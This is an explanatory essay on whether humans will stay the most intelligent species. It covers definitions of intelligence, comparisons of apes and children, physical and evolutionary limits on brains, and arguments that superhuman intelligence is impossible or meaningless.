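# Will humans remain the most intelligent species?

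## What does it mean to be the most intelligent species?

Humans (*Homo sapiens*) are the only animals known to write, prove theorems or build laboratories, and few biologists would dispute that they are the most intelligent living species. Two lines of research have made it less certain that they will remain so. Engineers are building machines that do more and more of the work that once needed a human mind. Geneticists have started to find DNA variants associated with differences in mental ability, and some people hope to use these variants to raise it. If people made a kind of being that replaced humans as the most intelligent, and perhaps the most powerful, on Earth, it would be humanity's successor.

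Whether humans could cease to be the most intelligent species depends partly on facts about brains and computers, and partly on what "intelligent", "species" and "more than human" mean.

### Three accounts of intelligence

In everyday use, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of tasks. Researchers who want to measure it have had to define it more exactly, and their definitions differ.

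Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, collected some seventy informal definitions from psychologists and computer scientists and looked for the common core. They state the result in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, and an environment is anything it might act in, from noughts and crosses to a stock market. They also gave the sentence a mathematical form. Call the agent π and the environment μ, and let V(π, μ) be the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. The agent's universal intelligence is then

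Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one. The weighting rewards agents that try simple explanations first.

No one can compute K in general, which is one reason the measure can't be used to score real agents directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges. The agent that scores highest on it is AIXI, an idealised design by Hutter that would need unlimited computing power. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". By their definition, an agent that slowly searches every possibility is as intelligent as one that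 relies on sudden insight, if both earn the same reward. Several of the writers they surveyed did include limited time or limited knowledge in their definitions of intelligence.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet separates intelligence from skill. A programmer can give a machine almost any skill by building in enough knowledge beforehand (its "priors") or by giving it enough practice, so its skill is little evidence of how it would cope with something new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skill, across a stated range of tasks and taking into account how unfamiliar they are. If two people reach the same level at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they are equally skilled. Chollet's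 ARC-AGI tests apply the idea with abstract puzzles that people find easy but that are hard to solve by memorising answers or by brute force.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that a pure performance standard can be so loose that existing systems meet it trivially, while Chollet's can be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. The choice of standard also changes the ranking. A machine that performed well because it had absorbed most of what people have written might outrank any human by the performance standard but fall below a child by Chollet's.

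Psychologists have the oldest measure. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Likewise, people who do well on one test of vocabulary, arithmetic or pattern completion tend to do well on the others. A statistical technique called factor analysis can extract from the scores a single dimension along which people differ, known as the general factor, or *g*. IQ tests estimate *g* and report it as a rank within the test-taker's age group, where 100 is the average and 15 points is one standard deviation.

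*g* works well for ranking people, but it summarises how people differ from one another, and the correlations behind it need not hold in anything else. People who are quick at mental arithmetic tend to reason well, for example, but a pocket calculator is quick at arithmetic and can't reason at all. A chimpanzee that can't read the questions on an IQ test has no IQ, rather than a low one, because there is no group of chimpanzees to rank it against.

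### Superintelligence, and what counts as a species

Superintelligence usually means a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A chess program does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do, only much faster; at ten thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that the group far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees, and no amount of extra time would let a human catch up. A successor would need only a modest lead to displace humans as the most intelligent species,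 so it would not have to be superintelligent in any of these senses.

"Species" has a stricter meaning in biology than in this debate. Most textbooks follow Ernst Mayr, who defined a species as a group of populations whose members interbreed in nature and do not interbreed with other groups. This definition works for apes but not for bacteria, which don't mate. It doesn't fit humans perfectly either, because *Homo sapiens* interbred with Neanderthals, and many living people carry some Neanderthal DNA. Under Mayr's definition, no machine belongs to a species, while people with edited genes and far greater mental ability would still be *Homo sapiens* as long as they could have children with other people.

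Writers who describe a line of machines as a species use the word in a looser sense, to mean a distinct kind that persists through generations, in which later members inherit most of their design from earlier ones. Copying and redesign take the place of mating. This is the sense that matters for the question of succession, which would be just as pressing if the machines never reproduced biologically.

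### More intelligent than which humans?

In a forum thread, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one contributor complains that people who argue about human-level AI run together a modern educated person, humanity as a whole, and a *Homo sapiens* picked at random from history. The complaint is fair. At least four yardsticks are in use:

- The typical person, an adult with an ordinary education and no special training in the task.
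- The best expert in each field. No human being meets this standard, since nobody is at once the best mathematician, the best surgeon and the best novelist.
- Humanity working together, with its sciences, firms and markets. Collective intelligence is what a group achieves by sharing knowledge, tools and labour, beyond what any member could do alone.
- People with their tools. The tools include AI systems, so this yardstick rises whenever the machines improve, for as long as people still add something to what the machines do.

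A machine could pass the first without coming close to passing the third. Headlines about "superhuman" systems seldom make clear which one the writer means.

### Apes and children

Humans are the most intelligent species today by any of these measures. Explaining why is harder, and the best evidence comes from comparing them with their nearest relatives. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares two explanations. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every task. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, children too young for school should be far ahead on social tasks and about level on the rest.

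Researchers gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one, tested understanding of space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, following or producing gestures, and "theory of mind", which here meant working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days.

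| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The overall pattern fits the second explanation well, but some individual results fit it less neatly. Chimpanzees did much better than the children at using the stick (74% against 23%, on a single trial), while the children did better at the three causal tasks that required a judgement before any handling. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Guessing also affects the comparison between domains, because a lucky guess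 could succeed in 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones. This makes the apes' drop from 68% on the physical tasks to 36% on the social ones look steeper than it is, though it doesn't remove the gap between apes and children on the same social tasks.

Humans also designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies had found no sign that apes do worse with human partners, and that the children were the shyer participants. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much as the apes had. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim about ravens. Either apes are no better than monkeys and ravens at these tasks, or the battery is too coarse to detect the differences. If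 it is too coarse, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it first appears.

The social divide is not absolute either. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look in anticipation at the spot where a person wrongly believes an object is, even when the chimpanzees know it is no longer there.

### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

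One experiment seemed to show a chimpanzee outperforming people on a memory task. Inoue and Matsuzawa taught six chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, published in 2007, compared the two best performers, a young male named Ayumu and his mother Ai, with nine university students. Five numerals appeared in random places, and white squares replaced them after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The player then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. The shortest exposure leaves no time to move the eyes around the screen. The students and Ai got worse as the exposure shrank. Ayumu stayed near 79% correct and clearly beat the students at the two shorter exposures.

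But Ayumu had trained extensively with masked numerals, and the students had not trained at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people practised the task and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students to outperform him, according to Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, which retracts Collins's own earlier enthusiasm. These results illustrate Chollet's point about experience, because a comparison of skill that ignores practice may measure differences in practice instead.

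Matsuzawa (2021), in *Primate Memory*, still maintains that no human, however practised, has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with all nine numerals. Both sides may be right, because his claim concerns a different version of the task, in which the numerals vanish only once the player touches the first. The evidence on working memory more broadly favours humans. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, review the experiments and estimate chimpanzee capacity at about two items, plus or minus one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, plus or minus two, for adult humans. That would place chimpanzees level with children of four or five. Even if Ayumu had stayed ahead of humans, it would have been in one narrow skill, and intelligence in the sense at issue covers many.

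### Brains or culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* argues that individual brainpower explains much less of human dominance than people suppose. In his view, people prosper because they copy one another faithfully, so useful techniques accumulate over generations until they exceed what any single person could invent. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* includes evidence for this view: European explorers died in places where local people knew how to live, and isolated groups that fell below a certain size lost the ability to make boats and other complex things. The timing also supports it, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for around 200,000 years or more, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000.

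Culture may also have caused larger brains to evolve. A letter in Inference outlines the "cultural brain hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, larger brains can store more useful behaviour, so more individuals survive and groups grow. Bigger groups offer more to learn, which favours still larger brains. The letter reports that data from primates fit the hypothesis's predictions well.

Critics answer that culture needs a mind able to acquire it. Apes in laboratories have lived among human teachers for decades without becoming anything like human. The chimpanzee Ai needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, and Matsuzawa, who has worked with her since 1977, considers the chimpanzee's capacity for language real but limited. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) discusses one possible explanation, that differences in how animals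 recognise and remember information could limit everything that depends on these abilities, including language, the preparation of meals and culture itself. Henrich's case has also lost some support, if the thread reports it correctly, because it drew partly on the supposed superiority of chimpanzee working memory.

The two explanations can also work together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo animals living in similar conditions and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. They suggest that selection for learning from others also improves learning alone. Two species are a small sample, but the idea is plausible, and it narrows the dispute to how much more able individual humans are than apes. Either they are far more able, or they are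 somewhat more able in a few respects, above all in copying, and that was enough for knowledge to start accumulating. The social learning results, 86% for toddlers and 10% for chimpanzees, lean towards the second.

If so, humanity leads mostly on the third and fourth yardsticks, and a machine that reasoned better than any individual person would not yet have surpassed what people can do together. Such a machine could also build on human knowledge, as today's language models do by learning from the written record that people have accumulated. The contributor who summarises Henrich doubts that anyone with the same code and computing power in 1950 could have got a language model to do very much, because there was no internet to train it on.

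## Is human intelligence close to a limit?

A well-known argument about the limits of human intelligence starts from the fact that farming and writing came late in the history of *Homo sapiens*. Evolution usually takes many generations to change a brain much, while culture can change within one. So if a line of apes slowly becomes more capable, its members will start building a civilisation about as soon as they can, before they are as capable as an ape could be. Bostrom concludes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*).

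If this argument is right, humans have close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. The argument concerns only that minimum, so it doesn't show that the maximum is far above human level. It also depends on the assumption that technology appeared soon after brains became good enough for it.

### How soon is "soon"?

Farming began 12,000 years ago, only some 480 generations, which is a short time in evolutionary terms. But our species goes back at least 8,000 generations, and if the earliest humans already had brains adequate for civilisation, it took a very long time to appear.

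Fossil skulls help somewhat in choosing between these readings. Brain volume rose from about 450 cm³ in *Australopithecus*, roughly the size of a great ape's, to between 1,350 and 1,500 cm³ in modern humans and Neanderthals, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) divides the rise into four phases. Brains changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stalled until 0.7 million years ago and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. These dates fit the argument, which requires growth to have ended at about the time farming began.

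Other evidence fits less well. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) describes the growth in brain size as highly irregular and finds that it happened separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out about 40,000 years ago without ever farming, so a large brain was evidently not enough to produce civilisation quickly.

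Evolution also had enough time to change human brains after farming began. Gingerich puts the typical change in brain volume from one generation to the next at 0.15 standard deviations. Seven such changes in the same direction would add a full standard deviation, so brains could have grown much larger in the 480 generations since then if selection had steadily favoured it. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that average brain size instead fell by about 10%, or one standard deviation, over the last 10,000 years. This makes it hard to argue that civilisation began partway through an increase in brain size that is still going on.

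The same record would also fit a plateau, in which brains stopped growing well before farming began because the costs of further growth outweighed the benefits. Civilisation would then have depended on something else, perhaps larger populations, more accumulated knowledge or the milder and steadier climate that followed the last ice age. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of that change in climate. Separate populations are unlikely to have crossed the same threshold of intelligence at almost the same time, so climate and culture look like better explanations. In that case, humans could be well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation.

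Skull measurements can't show whether human intelligence is close to a limit, because brain volume is a poor guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall, had a brain of around 430 cm³ but made sophisticated tools.

Even if brains did reach a plateau, it need not mark the limit of intelligence. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, so brains stop evolving to be larger when extra size no longer helps with that. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which the body divides its energy between the growth of brain, reproductive and other tissue. A bigger brain acquires more skill, and more skill brings in more food, though with diminishing returns. The model reproduces many features of brain and body size in six human and prehuman species, with large brains emerging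 as a by-product of selection for fertility. It relies on strong simplifications, such as a population of females that reproduce by cloning, so it shows only that this explanation is possible. If the explanation is correct, brains may have stopped getting larger for reasons that had little to do with how intelligent a brain can be.

### The speed, power and size of a brain

We can estimate more directly how far intelligence could exceed the human level by looking at what constrains the brain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) writes that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", mainly because they depend on a brain with limited cells, limited energy and slow internal communication, and other possible minds would be free of some or all of these limits. He adds that ability already varies among people and between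 species, and that machines have overtaken people at particular tasks.

Signals travel about two million times faster in optical fibre than in a fast nerve fibre. A fast nerve fibre carries signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 cm of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so a machine 300 km wide could send a signal from one side to the other in the same time.

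Neurons also fire slowly. They can fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a modern processor can run at two billion cycles a second, a difference Carlsmith puts at ten-million-fold. A computer doesn't therefore think ten million times faster, because a single neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, and a brain has nearly a hundred billion neurons working at once. But the brain has little room to speed up. Neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of our reasoning, fire only a few times a second on average, and *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites an estimate that the cortex could sustain an average of about seven.

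One reason to think that human intelligence isn't close to a limit is that the brain evolved in animals that had to get all their energy from food. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is a lot for an animal. It makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. A gorilla has about 30 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion and already needs to eat for some eight hours a day. Cooking, which releases more calories from food, may have helped human ancestors to fuel their larger brains. Most people can now easily get the 400 or so kilocalories a day that the brain uses, and machines don't depend on food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

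Hofman proposes that wiring limits the size of the human brain. Many people assume that birth sets the limit, because the skull has to pass through the mother's pelvis and upright walking favours a narrow pelvis. This conflict is the usual explanation for difficult human births. But human brains do much of their growing after birth, and Hofman argues that adult brains could become larger still without a radical change in the timing of early development. He doesn't think that heat or energy supply sets the limit either, citing calculations by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick that neither would stop growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size.

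Human working memory is also small, traditionally estimated at about seven items. *Artificial Stupidity* lists related bottlenecks, including a delay in responding to a second task while still dealing with the first. People need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers mainly because they can't hold all the intermediate results in their heads. A computer can keep millions of such results in memory.

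### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) give the slowest figure for human performance, estimating that people act, perceive and memorise at about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Typing shows how they calculate it. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters to a word, that makes ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader who has seen the preceding text can usually guess the next letter. The typist therefore produces

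2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

The estimate leaves out anything that doesn't affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts which key a person presses as information, but not slight differences in how hard they press it.

Fingers are not the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record-holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collect similar figures for many other activities:

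| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Tetris, expert level | about 7 |
| StarCraft, professional player | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Some entries are higher, so ten bits a second is only a rough order of magnitude. Even fifty would be tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

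Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Staying upright on rough ground does take a great deal of continuous adjustment. But his objection matters less for deliberate reasoning, which is the main concern in comparing humans with other minds.

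Zheng and Meister find no shortage of neurons that would explain the low rate. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decision-making, and the human prefrontal cortex contains enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. Even so, people follow one line of thought at a time. Chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine a hundred at once would have a huge advantage. One proposed explanation is that brains first evolved to steer animals towards food. An animal can be in only one place and move in one direction at a time, so its brain had no use for many simultaneous plans. Human thought may have inherited that design. If so, the limit comes from how brains evolved, and a mind organised differently need not share it.

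The gap would matter especially for learning. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in about 30 billion bits in a hundred years, or less than 4 gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could transfer that in about five minutes. People may absorb more than this, because the 10-bit figure may miss unconscious learning.

A low rate of output does not rule out deep thought. A mathematician who spends a year finding a one-line proof produces very few bits, while a machine could write a million lines in the same year and find nothing.

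### How much room does physics leave?

Whatever a mind is made of, it has to obey the laws of thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has an unavoidable cost in heat. Suppose that a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, with equal probability, and a machine resets it to 0 regardless. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, as heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

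E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain seems to use far more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by Bostrom that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, the minimum under Landauer's limit would be 0.0003 watts, and the brain uses about 67,000 times that. Nobody knows how to count a brain's operations properly, and each one might erase many bits. But even at a hundred bits per operation, the brain would use nearly 700 times the minimum. Computation that erases nothing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit.

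So physics allows far more computation than a brain performs on the same power. Carlsmith's claim also requires that more computation would yield more intelligence, and Landauer's limit doesn't establish that. A program that plays a game by checking every possible continuation, with 30 legal moves at each turn, needs 30 times as much computing to look one turn further ahead. A 67,000-fold increase would let it look only three turns further.

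Better methods can get much more from the same computing power, and modern AI is evidence that adding computing power can also help. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that enlarging artificial neural networks of a given design has been central to their improvement. In animals, brain size and intelligence are less closely linked. Elephants aren't more intelligent than humans, although their brains weigh 4 to 5 kg, about three times as much as human brains.

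### When a bigger brain is no better

Hofman makes the most detailed case that humans are near a limit. His argument starts from the number of connections in a network. If each of U units connects to every other one, in both directions, the network needs

C = U × (U − 1)

connections. Ten units need 90, and a hundred need 9,900. A growing brain can't keep up with that. It has to connect each part to a smaller share of the others, and the connections that remain get longer, which makes signals later unless the fibres also get thicker. Thicker fibres take up more space.

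White matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, takes up a larger share of the brain in larger-brained primates, from 9% in a pygmy marmoset to about 35% in a human. Hofman's model predicts that it would fill about half of a 3,000 cm³ brain. At around 3,500 cm³, two to three times the present human size, the space left for structures beneath the cortex would begin to shrink, and Hofman believes processing power would peak there. At about 8,750 cm³, the cortex and its wiring would leave no room for anything else.

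This is good evidence that natural selection couldn't go on improving the human brain simply by enlarging it. It is weaker evidence that people are already near the limit. Hofman's model puts modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum, which leaves some room even without a change of design. The peak in processing power is also inferred from the volume of certain brain structures, since nobody has measured how well a 3,500 cm³ primate brain would think. The curves assume that a larger brain would follow the same plan as existing ones, though Hofman acknowledges that new structures or more specialised regions could evolve.

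### When more of an ability makes things worse

Evolution might also have stopped short of greater intelligence because improving one ability damages another. Attention is an example, since a person has to decide again and again whether to persist with something or move on. Suppose that someone picking berries gathers a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6t) of a bush's fruit in t seconds and then needs five seconds to reach the next bush. The average harvest is

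(1 − e^(−0.6t)) ÷ (t + 5)

bushes a second. Leaving after one second gives 0.075, leaving after three gives 0.104, and leaving after ten gives 0.067. A picker who leaves too early would benefit from better concentration, but one who already stays for three seconds would do worse with more of it.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in experiments with stimulants. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs.

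A strong memory can also have disadvantages. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no distinct limits. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression and each one made the face look different. Forgetting details may help people see what different cases have in common. People with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore.

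Such trade-offs explain why evolution might stop improving a useful ability. Near the best compromise, a small gain in one trait is outweighed by the loss in another. But that compromise suits survival and reproduction in the conditions in which humans evolved, and it is unlikely to also be the best one for proving theorems. For example, deep absorption in a problem may help a mathematician, but it would have endangered a hunter who needed to notice an approaching leopard.

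### Which limits would bind any mind?

A machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, needs no food and can send signals about a million times faster than a nerve. It could also keep a detailed memory in one component and a simplified one in another, which would avoid some of the conflicts that arise when abilities share the same tissue. These restrictions apply to brains, and some apply only to brains that evolved as ours did. Whether there is a limit in principle to what any mind could understand is a separate question.

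The distance between parts matters in any mind, and it matters more when the parts are faster. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) puts the speed of signals inside computers at around 10⁸ metres a second. At two billion ticks a second, a signal travels only 5 cm per tick, so it needs 2,000 ticks to cross a warehouse 100 metres long. A neuron that fires 200 times a second leaves 5 milliseconds between spikes, during which a fast nerve signal could cross the brain three times. Relative to the speed of the parts, signals therefore cross a brain more quickly than a warehouse full of processors. According to the same paper, only about 20% of a computer's power goes into computing, and the rest is spent on transferring data. Hofman's wiring problem therefore applies to machines as well, though at a far larger scale than a skull.

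Landauer's limit applies to any mind that erases information. Some form of the berry picker's problem applies to any mind with finite resources, because it cannot pursue every possibility to the end. A machine could explore many possibilities at once, but it would still have to decide when to abandon each one.

The outside world also limits how fast a mind can learn. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* gives the example of a creature that can learn about objects only by touching them, and so can't learn about distant ones faster than it can walk to them. Much of science is limited in the same way. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, a faster mind might design a better trial or find an earlier sign that the drug is working, but observing the result directly would still take five years.

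## Could "smarter than human" be impossible or meaningless?

The known limits on brains and computers seem to leave plenty of room for intelligence above the human level. Some critics argue instead that "smarter than human" has no clear meaning, or that logic, mathematics or probability counts against such a mind whatever its hardware.

### Many kinds of thinking

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately, rather than a single quantity. He compares the usual scale, from small animals through geniuses to machines, with the old ladder of nature that put fish below mammals and mammals below people. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla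 by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that machines will be different from people rather than above them.

He is right that a single ranking depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose mind A solves 90% of a set of mathematical problems and finds 20% of the acorns it hid, while mind B solves 40% and finds 80%. A ranks higher only if mathematics makes up more than about 55% of the total score. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If a critic can choose the weights freely, the only average score an agent is guaranteed is its score on its worst task. Anyone who claims that a machine has general intelligence therefore has to state which tasks count and by how much.

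But a third mind, C, might solve 95% of the problems and find 85% of the acorns. C beats both A and B whatever the weights, so having many dimensions doesn't by itself prevent one mind from being smarter than another. To rule out C, Kelly needs a further claim from engineering, that no design can be the best at everything. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs but none very well. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

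A machine can avoid some of the trade-offs that constrain a brain, because its abilities don't have to share the same tissue. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) notes that one AI agent could contain many algorithms and choose among them to suit the problem.

A mind can matter without being better at everything. People can't match a squirrel's memory for acorns, but they decide whether to cut down the wood it lives in. Yampolskiy argues that an AI would be dangerous if it were superior to people in just a few strategic domains.

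### Could people understand anything?

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason for thinking that nothing could be as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond chimpanzees. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could understand. In his view, no idea is beyond people in the way that prime numbers are beyond cats.

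Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could also simulate any finite physical system. Building on this idea in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that, as far as present physics goes, no intelligent machine could compute anything a Turing machine can't, though it could take fewer steps. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can also carry out any program, so in principle people could follow everything a superintelligence computed.

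A person can follow a program's steps without understanding them, however. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks them up and copies out the answers that the rules give. The answers make sense to Chinese readers, but the man doesn't understand them. Searle was arguing against the claim that computers understand, but his example also shows that someone could work through a superintelligence's program by hand and learn nothing from it. Deutsch therefore needs a further claim, that human creativity can arrive at any explanation, and no theorem establishes that.

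Others deny that human minds are general. Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and he collects examples of things that people can't. One is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Another example, from Chollet, is that people are good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but are worse at finding the longest route than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited city. Software can also tell a person's sex and whether they smoke from a photograph of the retina, in which people see no sign of either.

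These examples are convincing evidence that people have specialised skills, but weaker evidence against Deutsch, because they are about what people can do without tools and his claim is about what people can explain. Nobody can picture four dimensions, but mathematicians prove theorems about them. Someone who can't see the signs of smoking in a retina could still understand a paper that explained them. So people could have highly specialised skills and still be universal explainers.

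### Is speed a difference in kind?

Deutsch accepts that minds can differ in speed and memory, and these differences could be enormous. A mind that worked 1,000 times as fast as a person would get through a 40-year career in about two weeks.

Kelly points out that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory. He uses this point against people who expect to run human minds on silicon, but it also makes Deutsch's claim less reassuring. A processor that takes two billion steps a second does as much in one second as a person taking one step a second would do in 63 years. That people could follow its work in principle is therefore little evidence that they could do so in practice.

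If a task would take a person longer than a lifetime, they are too slow to ever finish it. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long a person would need to learn something, and counting it as humanly impossible if it would take more than 120 years. Deutsch's supporters can reply that understanding seldom requires every detail. A chemist can understand why wood burns without tracking each molecule. People can also divide long work among many colleagues and generations, and use computers to make up for slow brains and poor memories.

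This is a good answer about what humanity might eventually understand, but it doesn't help much in a contest. A company that needs 40 years to work out a reply to a plan its rival made in two weeks has lost, even if it would eventually have come up with the same plan. So a difference in speed can have the same effect on who wins as a difference in kind, even if it doesn't change what each side could eventually know.

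### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers have argued that people can do something that no computer can, however fast. They appeal to a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check any proof. For every consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, F would contradict itself. Since F is consistent, it can't prove G, and that makes G true.

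John Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, applied this to minds in 1961. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) traces his argument and its later history. In outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose that some machine is equivalent to a human mathematician. Everything it can prove belongs to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, there is a sentence G that the machine can't prove.
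3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't. The same goes for any other machine.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in several books, starting in 1989. He concluded that mathematicians don't find truths by following a procedure they could know to be sound. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he conjectured that the brain uses quantum effects to do what no Turing machine could.

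A common reply is that step 3 claims too much. The mathematician can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. Dropping the "if" requires knowing that F is consistent. But F would have to capture everything a human mathematician could ever prove, and nobody could write down such a system, let alone check it for contradictions. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave another reply in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than he is.

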